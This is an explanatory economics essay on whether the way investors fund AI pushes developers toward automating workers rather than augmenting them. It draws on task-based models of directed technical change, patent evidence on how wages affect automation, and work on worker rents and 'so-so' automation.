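# How investor incentives steer AI development toward automation or augmentation

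## Automation, augmentation and who pays for AI

Companies can build artificial intelligence (AI) for automation or augmentation. Economists use the word automation for technology that lets machines or software do tasks people did before. Augmentation is technology that makes people more productive at their tasks or able to do new ones. Both kinds of AI cost a great deal to develop, and most investors who fund them expect a return. Does the way investors finance AI affect which kind companies build?

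In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that leading firms see more profit in automating workers' expertise than in making it more valuable, and that too little money therefore goes into AI that helps workers. They wrote the paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution. They acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of where the money goes and that they rely on anecdote. Their abstract for Brookings states that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment, but in the working-paper edition (2026) they write only that these failures "may lead to" it. Because the evidence is thin, the tilt toward automation is best treated as a hypothesis.

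### Tasks, expertise and five kinds of technology

A task is a unit of work that a person or machine can do to help produce something. Most jobs combine many tasks, so a machine can change a job considerably without eliminating it. Acemoglu and colleagues use "expertise" to mean the know-how that a task requires. Expertise commands high pay only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions. In the United States, guards need one to three days of training and earn around $40,000 a year, while controllers need years of classes and apprenticeship and earn around $145,000.

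New technology can change both the demand for expertise and its scarcity. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds, which they illustrate mostly with examples from electrical work. They expect all five to raise output per hour, but to differ in how they affect the value of expertise and the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
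|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better, cheaper or faster at tasks they already do | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating | Moves tasks from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down |
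| Expertise-leveling | Lets a new group of workers do tasks that used to need other people's expertise | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New-task-creating | Creates tasks that need new human expertise | Ethernet, fiber optics | Up | Up |

Simple arithmetic explains the last column. Suppose a product takes 100 tasks, spending always divides evenly among them, and people do 60, so labor's share is 60 percent. A better hand tool speeds up some of those 60 tasks but leaves them all with people, so the share stays the same. A robot that takes over ten of them cuts it to 50 percent. An invention that adds ten new tasks for people raises it to 70 out of 110, or about 64 percent. Real spending does not divide so evenly. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that if machines improved at every task at once, work would shift away from people much as it does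 under automation. This may matter for general-purpose AI, which developers improve across many tasks together.

Wages need not move with the labor share. If electric wire strippers let installers wire more buildings, but the price of an installation falls faster than output rises, installers earn less. Automation also hurts some workers far more than others. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time on typing and editing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened the skill that studios pay them for.

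### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three imaginary AI products for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 such mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Most train in the military or in a federally approved program, and they must pass federal exams to be certified.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a set of cameras, microphones and sensors on a hard hat, with software that tells the wearer what to do. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane, and they hope eventually to replace the wearer with a robot. If the device worked as promised, airlines would have no reason to keep paying for certified skill. Mechanics' pay would fall even if cheaper maintenance led airlines to hire more of them.

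A trained mechanic using the AMT Assistant uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes. The software suggests tests and repairs, advises on regulations, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases for training. The mechanic still needs experience and judgment, and can take on rarer and harder faults than before.

AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them in the field. By assumption, almost nobody does this work yet, so the trainees don't undercut anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues count Liftoff as unequivocally good for workers but concede that such cases may be rare. In a few years, though, today's trainees will be the established experts, and they may resent a later version that trains their competitors faster.

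The Assistant and Liftoff both augment workers in the ordinary sense, but senior mechanics have reason to fear the Assistant. It lets juniors do work that airlines used to reserve for veterans, which makes the veterans' skill less scarce. The blood oximeter in the table had a similar effect. Measuring blood oxygen once took someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician with an oximeter can do it alone.

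Ride-hailing apps may be the clearest example of the conflict. They removed the need to know a city's streets or own a taxi medallion, which opened taxi driving to almost any adult with a car and a phone. Acemoglu and colleagues count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and about 780,000 in 2018. (Their main text gives the rise as around 60 percent, but these counts imply closer to 170 percent.) Over the same years, the drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. The apps augmented the millions of people who gained a way to earn money, but incumbent drivers probably lost income, so calling the apps "augmentation" is misleading for them.

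### Is "pro-worker AI" a usable idea?

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only technology that creates new tasks meets that definition without qualification. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied in his newsletter that he did not know what the term meant and doubted that anyone did. He argues that expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads capabilities will tend to lower their price, yet the definition requires a technology to both expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. He uses his own profession, education, as an example. Literacy paid well when few people could read, and universal schooling eliminated that premium, but nobody concludes that schooling was bad for workers.

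Gans also argues that economists cannot reliably predict what a tool will do to jobs, and that governments should identify what the market is mispricing, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels, before they promote one kind of technology. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, makes the same argument. It also cites the history of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service.

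Acemoglu and colleagues define "pro-worker" technology by its effect on the market value of skill, and they note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" can differ. Mass literacy reduced the premium earned by the literate few, but it was still a very good thing. The objection about education is therefore weaker than it looks. The main problem is the label, which sounds like a judgment about welfare. The definition is not strictly contradictory either, because pay depends on demand as well as scarcity. Fiber optics, for example, created demand for installers' knowledge that hardly anyone had wanted before. The premium for that knowledge may shrink as more people train, but there is still demand for the work.

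Gans's argument about prediction is stronger, and the best evidence for it comes from the paper he criticizes. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their jobs and checks the results, with Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two technologies differ little. They consider only the assistant potentially pro-worker, because of what each company intends, but they cannot tell whether employers will end up using it as Amazon uses Flex. Even new work is hard to classify. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the skills were common or quick to learn and the pay was low.

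In an earlier lecture, *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, Gans (2025) also questioned the model behind such classifications. Economists who use it assume that robots could do any task and will do those for which they have a lower opportunity cost than people, meaning that less is given up by using them there. The analysis therefore leaves out what AI can actually do.

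These objections make it risky to sort AI products in advance into good and bad for workers, but they matter less for a narrower inquiry. Researchers can observe whether a company sells its product as a replacement for workers or as a tool for them, and later measure who does the tasks and how pay changed, without agreeing on what "pro-worker" means.

### Who pays

Funding for AI comes from five main sources. Venture capital funds, which usually last about ten years, pool money to buy stakes in young companies and sell them later. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion of venture investment worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, with billions going into a small number of AI deals, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Estimates of AI's share vary with what is counted. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit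 $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports 82.7 percent of American deal value in the first three quarters, while International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives a lower figure. Large technology firms spend more than venture funds do. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably spend over $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

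Those firms' profits no longer cover their spending. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was negative in the third quarter. Lenders fill part of the gap. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, expected firms to turn from cash flow to debt, with private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders) playing a fast-growing role. Some of this debt stays off the companies' balance sheets, which *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, also by BIS authors, calls "shadow borrowing".

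Public shareholders also fund AI. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) closed a stock market flotation in November that raised about $93.5 billion, and sold a further $26.0 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Such stakes can make an AI developer's suppliers its investors as well. Quartz (2026) reported that the BIS has warned of circular deals, in which chipmakers and cloud companies buy into AI developers that then commit to buying their chips or computing. Governments provide much less funding, though they also influence AI as buyers and regulators. The American federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, according to figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

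### Three links in the claim

The claim that investors' incentives steer AI toward automation holds only if three separate things are true.

One claim is that automation pays investors more than it is worth to society, relative to the alternatives. Economists call what an investment earns its owner the private return, and what it is worth to everyone affected the social return. Profitable automation isn't a problem in itself, since it often lowers prices and frees people for other work. The claim requires a gap between the two returns that is wider for automation than for augmentation or new-task creation. Gans wants economists to identify this mispricing first. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute it to misaligned incentives among the buyers and developers of AI, the inertia of existing business models and the field's attachment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean machines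 that exceed all human capabilities. They also consider the more innocent possibility that tools that support workers are harder to build or simply less profitable, but doubt that this is the full explanation.

For their incentives to steer AI development, investors must also respond to the difference in returns between automation and augmentation. They clearly watch returns in general. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after the company reported strong earnings but raised the lower end of its forecast for capital spending. Phillips interprets the fall as a sign of growing concern about the cost of data centers, which is different from a preference for automation or augmentation. A lender to a data center needs the borrower to repay, and may not know or care what customers do with the computing. Engineers and executives could also be driven more by belief in AGI than by profit, in which case they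 might build much the same systems even if their funders had different motives.

The last requirement is that investors' choices change what AI is built to do. This is hard to establish because the same data center and underlying model can serve one product that replaces custodians and another that advises them. Acemoglu and colleagues write that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision for using existing technology. If they are right, employers may choose between automation and augmentation after investors have paid. But Acemoglu and colleagues also think money could matter earlier, because AI companies that have learned to sell automation to businesses tend to keep developing it, and start-ups build what those companies will buy. If so, investors' influence should be easier to find in the products start-ups design and sell than in spending on chips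 and data centers.

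## How expected profit decides which technologies get invented

Investors can steer AI development only if expected profit influences what inventors work on. Economists use the term directed technical change for the idea that expected profit affects which kinds of technology people invent, as well as how much. Profit does not necessarily favor automation. In older models, profit-seeking inventors make workers more productive, and the models mainly address which workers. In a newer model, inventors can also replace workers, but each round of automation makes the next one less attractive, at least as long as machines are not too cheap.

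In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks remarked that a change in the relative prices of labor and capital is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that saves on whatever has become more expensive. But as the economist Wilfred Salter objected in 1960, a firm wants to cut its total costs, and a dollar saved on machinery is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. Hicks also did not explain who does the inventing or how they make money from it.

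Acemoglu (2001) credits a group of economists in the 1960s, among them Edmund Phelps, with the first systematic study of what determines technical change. Their models did not include inventors who sold inventions for a profit. Around 1990, growth theorists began to model inventors as patent holders who charge monopoly prices, and Acemoglu used their tools to rebuild the 1960s theory. His version confirmed many of the older conclusions and added that inventors may have good reason to design for workers who are plentiful, a possibility absent from Hicks's remark.

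### Price and market size

In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) generalized an argument he had first made about skilled workers in 1998. The argument applies, for example, to an economy with two kinds of workers, college graduates and everyone else, where each kind makes its own goods with its own machines. An inventor can design a machine for either group at the same cost and holds a patent on the result.

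Let h be the number of graduates per non-graduate, and p the price of the graduates' goods relative to the price of the non-graduates' goods. The profit from inventing for graduates, relative to the profit from inventing for non-graduates, is then

v = p^(1/β) × h

where β is the share of each good's revenue that goes to workers. If v is above 1, inventors do better by designing for graduates.

The p term is the price effect. Goods made by graduates are expensive when graduates are rare, and when those goods sell for more, their producers buy more machines. The price effect therefore favors inventing machines for scarce workers. The h term is the market-size effect. A machine for graduates sells more copies when there are more graduates to use it, so this effect favors inventing machines for abundant workers.

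A rise in the number of graduates therefore pushes v in both directions at once. The net result depends on how easily employers can use one kind of worker in place of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which employers change the ratio of graduates to non-graduates when the relative wage changes by 1 percent. If σ is high, extra graduates hardly depress the price of their goods, because buyers readily switch to them. Since p depends on h, one can substitute it out. Leaving aside a constant, this gives

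v = n^(−1/σ) × h^(1 − 1/σ)

where n is the number of machine types that already exist for graduates relative to the number for non-graduates. The exponent on h is positive if σ is above 1 and negative if it is below 1. The table works through a doubling of h, with every quantity starting at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative profit from inventing for graduates | Graduates' relative wage after inventors respond |
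|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 2 | 1.59 | 2.00 |

The price effect in the second column is also the graduates' relative wage before inventors respond. With σ at 1.5, doubling the supply of graduates cuts their relative wage to 0.63 of its old level. Inventing for graduates now pays 26 percent more than inventing for others, so inventors shift toward graduates, and the wage recovers to 0.71. With σ at 3, the wage ends up at twice its starting level. In this version of the model, the wage finishes above its starting point whenever σ exceeds 2, and the threshold is lower if inventors can build on earlier inventions for the same group. In the top row, inventors turn away from graduates, but graduates still gain from the change. When σ is that low, the two groups' work is complementary, so better-equipped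 non-graduates increase the demand for graduates.

In the 1998 article, Acemoglu used this mechanism to explain changes in American wages. The share of college graduates in the workforce grew quickly in the 1970s, and their pay premium over other workers fell, as expected. In the 1980s the premium rose steeply, even though graduates were more plentiful. Acemoglu argued that the larger number of graduates had made it worthwhile to design technology for them. Labor economists usually estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between college and non-college workers, at around 1.4 to 2. Values in that range are high enough for the market-size effect to dominate, but they explain a full reversal of the fall in the premium only if inventors were also building on earlier work.

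Larger markets do seem to attract inventors. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo review several cases in *Demographics and Automation* (2021). Policies that increased vaccination led to more clinical trials of new vaccines, and drug innovation increased for growing patient groups. The American Civil War cut Britain's imports of American cotton and raised its imports of Indian cotton, which needed different weaving machines. Weaving patents increased rapidly, and the new machines more than reversed the initial change in the relative price of the two cottons.

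None of this gives profit-seeking inventors a reason to prefer automation. Every invention in the 2002 model makes some group of workers more productive, and no invention takes their tasks away. For an inventor in that economy, a hundred million office workers would be a large market for office tools.

### Automating old tasks or creating new ones

To study replacement, economists need a model in which machines can take over tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, describe production as a range of tasks, ordered by how good people are at them relative to machines. Let W be the hourly wage, γ (gamma) the number of units of a task that a worker completes in an hour, and R the cost of having a machine complete one unit. A worker's cost per unit is W/γ. An employer automates the task if the technology exists and

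R < W/γ

A worker who earns $30 an hour and completes two units an hour costs $15 per unit, so a machine that costs $10 per unit is cheaper. At $18 an hour, the worker costs $9 per unit and keeps the task, even though the machine is available.

Researchers can find ways to automate tasks that only people could do before, or they can create new, more complex versions of existing tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in the new versions, which replace older ones that machines may already be doing. In a simplified version of their model with a fixed stock of machines, they find that automation reduces employment and labor's share of income and may reduce wages, and that new tasks have the opposite effects.

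In the full model, a limited pool of researchers chooses between the two kinds of project according to expected profit, which depends on how much each invention would save its users. Suppose one team could automate a task that a worker does twice an hour, with a machine that would do it for $10 per unit. Machines already do a second task for $10 per unit, and another team could create a new version of it that a worker could do six times an hour. Assume both projects cost the same and serve equally large markets, and that the inventors keep whatever they save their customers.

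| Hourly wage | Worker's cost per unit, existing task | Saving from automating it | Worker's cost per unit, new task | Saving from creating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $12 | $2 | $4 | $6 |
| $30 | $15 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $36 | $18 | $8 | $6 | $4 |

At a wage of $30 an hour, automating the next task and creating a new one are equally profitable. Suppose a burst of automation pushes the wage down to $24. Automating the next task now saves only $2 per unit, while a new task saves $6, so researchers switch to creating new tasks. This raises demand for labor, and the wage climbs back toward $30. If it overshoots to $36, automation becomes more profitable again. Under suitable conditions, the full model therefore settles into what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a balanced growth path, where researchers automate old tasks and create new ones at matching rates and the labor share stays roughly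 stable.

Pay does not have to fall for this to work. Suppose automation cuts labor's share of a whole economy from 60 to 50 percent, as the robot did for the product with 100 tasks. Average pay falls if output rises by less than 20 percent. If output rises by 30 percent, pay rises by about 8 percent, much less than output per worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo write in an MIT research brief on the 2018 article that automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, which makes new tasks that use human labor cheaper and more profitable to introduce. Automation also starts with the tasks that people are worst at, so the next task in line has a higher γ and a machine saves less by taking it over.

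### When the correction fails

Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a powerful force but write in the same brief that there is "no guarantee" it is powerful enough. It can fail in several ways, some of them plausible for AI.

The balance between the two projects fails most severely when machines are cheap. In the example above, the projects are equally profitable when the wage is three times the machine's cost per unit (setting W/2 − R equal to R − W/6 gives W = 3R). If that cost drops from $10 to $3, they are equally profitable only at a wage of $9 an hour. If it drops to $1, the wage must be $3, which people may refuse to work for or a minimum wage may forbid. With the machine at $3 and the wage still at $24, automating the existing task saves $9 per unit, while the new task loses money from the start because a worker costs $4 for something a machine already does for $3. All the researchers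 then work on automation. In the full model too, machines eventually do every task if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to the wage.

A milder failure occurs if automation becomes permanently easier to invent. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish this from a temporary burst of automation, which the economy undoes over time. Suppose automation projects become half as expensive, so that the same budget pays for either two automation projects or the creation of one new task. The balancing wage in the example then falls from $30 to about $26. Researchers keep creating new tasks, but the economy settles at a lower labor share and lower employment.

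The correction may also be slow and uneven. In an extension with workers of different skill levels, inequality rises while the economy adjusts, both when automation speeds up and when researchers introduce new tasks. A worker replaced by a machine may gain little from new tasks that appear ten years later and that others are better qualified to do.

Researchers also respond to the wage that employers actually pay. If that wage includes a worker rent, meaning pay above what the worker could earn in the next best job, researchers may automate more than is good for society even while the correction is working. Nobody in the model has to raise money. Researchers work on whichever project is worth more, so the model does not include funds that must sell their stakes by a certain date or that know how to sell only one kind of product.

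### Do higher wages lead to more automation patents?

The argument depends on inventors paying attention to labor costs. Siemens, a German engineering company that sells factory automation worldwide, wrote in its 2018 annual report that customers want to "improve cost position" and "streamline production", but never mentioned labor costs directly. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) quote these phrases as euphemisms for cutting labor costs, then test whether companies like Siemens invent more automation when their customers' workers become more expensive.

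Hémous and colleagues first had to identify automation patents, because patent offices file inventions under detailed technology codes and there is no code for automation. They searched the text of European machinery patents for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor", and calculated how common these terms were in each technology category. They classified the top 5 percent of categories as automation, and counted every machinery patent worldwide in those categories as an automation patent. This method will misclassify some patents. As a check, they looked at American industries that used more automation-intensive equipment, and found that routine tasks and the labor share had declined there relative to other industries.

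They also needed changes in wages that the inventing companies had not caused. For each company they averaged manufacturing labor costs across 41 countries, giving more weight to countries where the company had patented its machinery inventions between 1971 and 1994. Companies rarely pay for a patent in a country where they don't expect to sell. The average therefore changes differently over time for a company with many Italian customers than for one with many Japanese customers. The sample runs from 1997 to 2011 and includes 3,236 companies, which filed a little over half of the world's internationally protected automation patents in machinery. In stricter versions of the analysis, Hémous and colleagues compared companies within the same home country and year, so a German tax reform that changed both German wages and German research budgets would not distort the result.

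They found that when low-skill labor costs in a company's markets rise by 1 percent, the company files 2.2 to 3.6 percent more automation patents two years later. The increase is 4.2 to 5.3 percent when they use only wages outside the company's home country. These effects are large, but low-skill wages typically differ by only about 3 percent once the analysis removes fixed differences between companies and industry-wide trends. A difference of that size would lead to roughly 6 to 15 percent more automation patents.

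Higher wages for college graduates had the opposite effect, of a similar size. Hémous and colleagues explain that factory automation replaces low-skill workers but needs skilled people to program, run and maintain it, so it becomes less attractive when skilled workers' wages rise.

The same companies' other machinery patents, such as those for more reliable or energy-efficient equipment, responded weakly to wages, and in most versions of the analysis the effect was indistinguishable from zero. This is probably the most convincing part of the study, because a general boom in demand for machinery should have raised both kinds of patent. Policy changes that directly altered labor costs also affected automation patents. Higher minimum wages led to more of them. The Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which economists credit with increasing labor supply and lowering labor costs in Germany, led foreign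 companies with more German exposure to file fewer automation patents, in absolute terms and relative to their other machinery patents.

Statistical designs like this can overstate how certain a result is, because companies that sell in the same countries experience the same shocks. In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Hémous and colleagues tested for this by randomly reassigning whole wage histories among countries and rerunning the analysis 4,000 times. The real low-skill estimate differed from the random ones at the 5 percent significance level in seven of nine versions. The two exceptions both mix home and foreign wages, and all three versions that use only foreign wages pass easily.

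One of their side results bears on the idea that AI companies that have learned to sell automation will keep developing it. Machinery makers with more past automation patents did not specialize further in automation, and if anything filed somewhat fewer automation patents. But companies whose inventors worked in countries with a lot of automation knowledge filed more. In this industry, then, automation inventions seem to encourage further automation at other companies rather than at the same company, and a wage increase can keep affecting invention after the first response.

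### Aging workforces and migrant labor

Demography, like wages, is a way to measure how scarce workers are. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that older workers are less suited to manual production tasks than middle-aged and younger ones, so an aging country runs short of production workers and has more reason to automate. They apply the task model's automation rule to the wage of middle-aged workers. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers. Japan had 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7, and all three were aging faster.

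Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the aging of countries' workforces with their growth in robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured aging as the change in the ratio of workers over 56 to those between 21 and 55. A 10-percentage-point increase in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, while the average increase over the period was 3. Aging alone accounts for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. They estimate that with Germany's demographic trends, the United States would have closed half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries.

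Automation could itself affect a country's age structure, for example by discouraging young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birthrates from decades earlier to predict aging, and got very similar results. They also found that current and future aging predicted robot adoption but past aging did not, which is consistent with companies planning ahead. Aging had no such effect on manual machine tools or computers, which are not designed to replace production workers.

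Most of this evidence concerns adoption, the purchase of existing machines. To study invention, Acemoglu and Restrepo look at patents and exports. Countries that age faster patent and export more automation technology, but not more technology of other kinds. These exports make the machines available elsewhere, so American factories can buy robots designed for Germany's shortage of workers. Comparisons of countries are weaker evidence than comparisons of companies because countries differ in so many ways, but the results hold after controlling for education and women's participation in the workforce.

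Migration policy offers a different kind of test because governments sometimes change the supply of workers abruptly. The Bracero program brought Mexican workers to American farms until 1964. San (2023), as summarized by Hémous and colleagues, found that the loss of these workers led to relatively more innovation related to labor-intensive crops. Clemens and colleagues (2018), cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo, found that farms responded by adopting mechanical harvesters and switching to crops that were easier to mechanize. San compared crops and did not measure automation directly, so some of the new inventions may have saved something other than labor.

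Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020) studied the reverse case, an increase in labor supply. They used a German immigrant settlement policy that added more workers to some local labor markets than to others, and found that the increase discouraged automation innovation there, which agrees with the result for the Hartz reforms. Neither San nor Danzer and colleagues estimate how much invention responds to a given change in wages or follow individual companies, so their work supports the direction of the effect that Hémous and colleagues found but not its size.

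Together, these studies make a good case that costly labor encourages inventors to automate and cheap labor discourages them. The self-correction also depends on cheap labor leading inventors to create new tasks for people, and the evidence for that is thin. The closest test is the finding that machinery patents outside automation barely respond to low-skill wages. But those patents can cover improvements such as a more reliable loom, which creates no new task, and new tasks may come from inventions not classified as machinery.

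### From machinery to AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson apply the task framework to AI in their 2026 paper, but have no estimate like the one for machinery. The basic rule should still apply, since an employer considering an AI system will compare its cost with W/γ, just as a factory owner does with a robot. However, the numbers for machinery may not hold for AI at all, and for skilled workers even the sign is uncertain.

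Between 1997 and 2011, higher pay for graduates made automation less attractive because graduates operated the machines. AI can do graduates' own work, such as writing software, drafting contracts and reading medical scans. Higher pay for skilled workers should therefore encourage inventors to automate if AI mostly replaces those workers, but could still discourage automation if AI mostly depends on them for supervision and checking. The research on machinery cannot settle this, and Hémous and colleagues call for studies of how rising high-skill wages influence recent automation technologies such as AI, according to *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a University of Zurich press release on their article.

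AI also makes the task model's most important assumption less plausible, which is that people start out better than machines at new tasks. The assumption was reasonable for industrial robots, which engineers had to design and program for each job. But a general-purpose AI model may be able to do a new task soon after someone thinks of it. If so, creating new tasks would no longer raise the demand for labor much, however low wages went, and the correction would be much weaker. People might keep an advantage in tasks that need physical presence, legal responsibility or a customer's trust, and the correction would then still work for those tasks but not for others.

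The condition about cheap machines also matters more for software. A second welding robot costs nearly as much to build as the first, but a developer that has trained a model can apply it to another task for little more than the cost of computing. That cost includes a share of the large spending on data centers, so R is not zero, but it can fall across thousands of tasks at the same time. A machinery maker chooses between an automation project and another kind of project, while an AI developer that improves its model makes both kinds cheaper at once.

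Economists would also find it hard to repeat the machinery study for AI. Hémous and colleagues could compare companies because each sold to a different mix of countries with different wages. The largest AI developers sell much the same models to customers almost everywhere, which leaves little variation to compare, and they don't have to patent what they learn. Start-ups vary more in what they sell and to whom, but the machinery study doesn't cover them, because its sample included only companies with at least one patent from before 1995 and patents in more than one country. The best measurements of how companies respond to wages therefore come from long-established manufacturers like Siemens, which can pay for research out of their own revenue, while many of the companies now designing AI products depend on venture capital.

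## Why automating can pay investors more than it is worth to society

Taxes can make the private and social returns on a machine differ, but economists have found several reasons why they might differ even without taxes.

### The premium in the wage

Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $30 in her next best job. The extra $10 is a worker rent. A machine can do her job for $36 an hour, so the firm buys it and saves $4 an hour. She moves to the $30 job and loses $10 an hour, so together they are $6 an hour worse off. If the $30 wage equals the value of what she produces in the new job, society is spending $36 on machinery to free up labor worth $30.

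The rent also helps whoever sells the machine. A firm that pays $40 for labor will pay up to $40 for a substitute, so a start-up that can supply one at a cost of $36 can make a profit, and its investors can expect a return. If the wage were $30, no firm would pay enough to cover the start-up's cost.

Workers can earn rents because a firm pays extra so that they work hard without constant supervision, because they bargain for higher pay, or because licensing rules limit who may do the job. Extra pay for danger or for a rare skill is not a rent. If a worker needs $40 to put up with a dangerous job, her labor costs society $40, and replacing her with a $36 machine saves $4.

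Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add rents to the task model. Firms compare the machine with the wage they pay, so they automate wastefully whenever

next best wage < cost of the machine < actual wage

with each term measured per unit of the task. Even if engineers are equally likely to find ways to automate high-rent and low-rent tasks, firms save more on the high-rent ones and so automate more of them. Automation then pushes workers out of the jobs that paid them best.

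Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country, and estimated what share of its tasks each group lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. They based the estimates on which industries a group worked in, how much of the routine work it did there, and how far robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery had reduced labor's share of income in those industries. Groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15 to 20 percent of theirs.

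According to the theory, the lowest-paid members of each group earn no rents, so their pay should fall only because demand for the whole group falls. Higher-paid members should lose more because they also lose their rents, except at the very top, where firms cannot automate some of the best-paid jobs. The data matched this pattern. For every additional 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group, by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and by about as much at the 99th percentile as at the bottom.

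In a second test, Acemoglu and Restrepo identified high-rent jobs directly, as those that pay more than similar workers earn elsewhere, that people rarely quit, or whose loss leads to a large pay cut. Workers exposed to automation had moved out of such jobs. Together, the two methods suggest that the automated jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could otherwise have earned. Losing these rents accounts for a fifth of the fall in exposed groups' relative wages.

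Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, and that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. The evidence on wages is more solid than this productivity figure, which depends on a model that treats rents as rigid. If the worker in the example could keep her job by accepting $35 an hour, the firm would have no reason to buy the machine, and there would be no waste. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that rents need only be slow to adjust, and that the shift out of high-rent jobs shows rents did not adjust fully.

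Some of the apparent rents could also be compensation for unpleasant work. Removing wage differences linked to job quality lowered one estimate of the rent from 37 to 28 percent. The measure of job quality averaged 1977 survey data over whole industries, so it may have missed some of these differences.

### So-so automation

Acemoglu calls technologies "so-so" if they are "good enough to be adopted" but barely raise productivity (quoted in Harré 2025, *From Firms to Computation*). Three machines that could replace the $40 worker show why the term matters.

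| Hourly cost of the machine | Firm's gain | Worker's loss | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | $4 | $10 | −$6 |
| $28 | $12 | $10 | $2 |
| $15 | $25 | $10 | $15 |

The firm's gain exceeds society's by $10 in every row because the worker loses her $10 rent. Only the mediocre machine makes society poorer. A very good machine also eliminates her rent, but it saves the firm more than she loses.

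Mediocre automation is also worse for wages. In a simplified case where groups of workers do not compete for each other's tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo show that a group's average pay changes by approximately

(g − d)/σ − r × d

where g is the growth in the economy's output, d is the share of the group's tasks that firms automate, and r is how far rents in those tasks exceed the group's average. As before, σ is an elasticity of substitution, but this time between tasks, and they set it at 0.5. Suppose a group loses 10 percent of its tasks and r is 0.35. If automation raises output by 10 percent, the group's pay falls by 3.5 percent. If it raises output by only 1 percent, pay falls by 21.5 percent. In practice the displaced workers would take some tasks from other groups, which would spread the loss.

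So-so automation is not always wasteful. Without rents or some other distortion, a firm would buy a machine only if it cost less than the labor it replaced was worth elsewhere, so even a mediocre machine would raise total output a little. The replaced workers could still lose, but that would be a problem of distribution. The claim that investors overpay for so-so automation therefore depends on rents or another of the distortions below.

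### Who shares the gains

A firm may also prefer automation because it would have to share the gains from augmentation with its workers. Suppose a new tool would add $12 an hour to the value of the $40-an-hour worker's output, after paying for the tool. It would also make her harder to replace, so she might bargain for half the gain and leave the firm $6. A machine that does her job for $32 an hour would save the firm $8. The firm would choose the machine, although the tool adds $12 an hour to what society produces and the machine subtracts $2.

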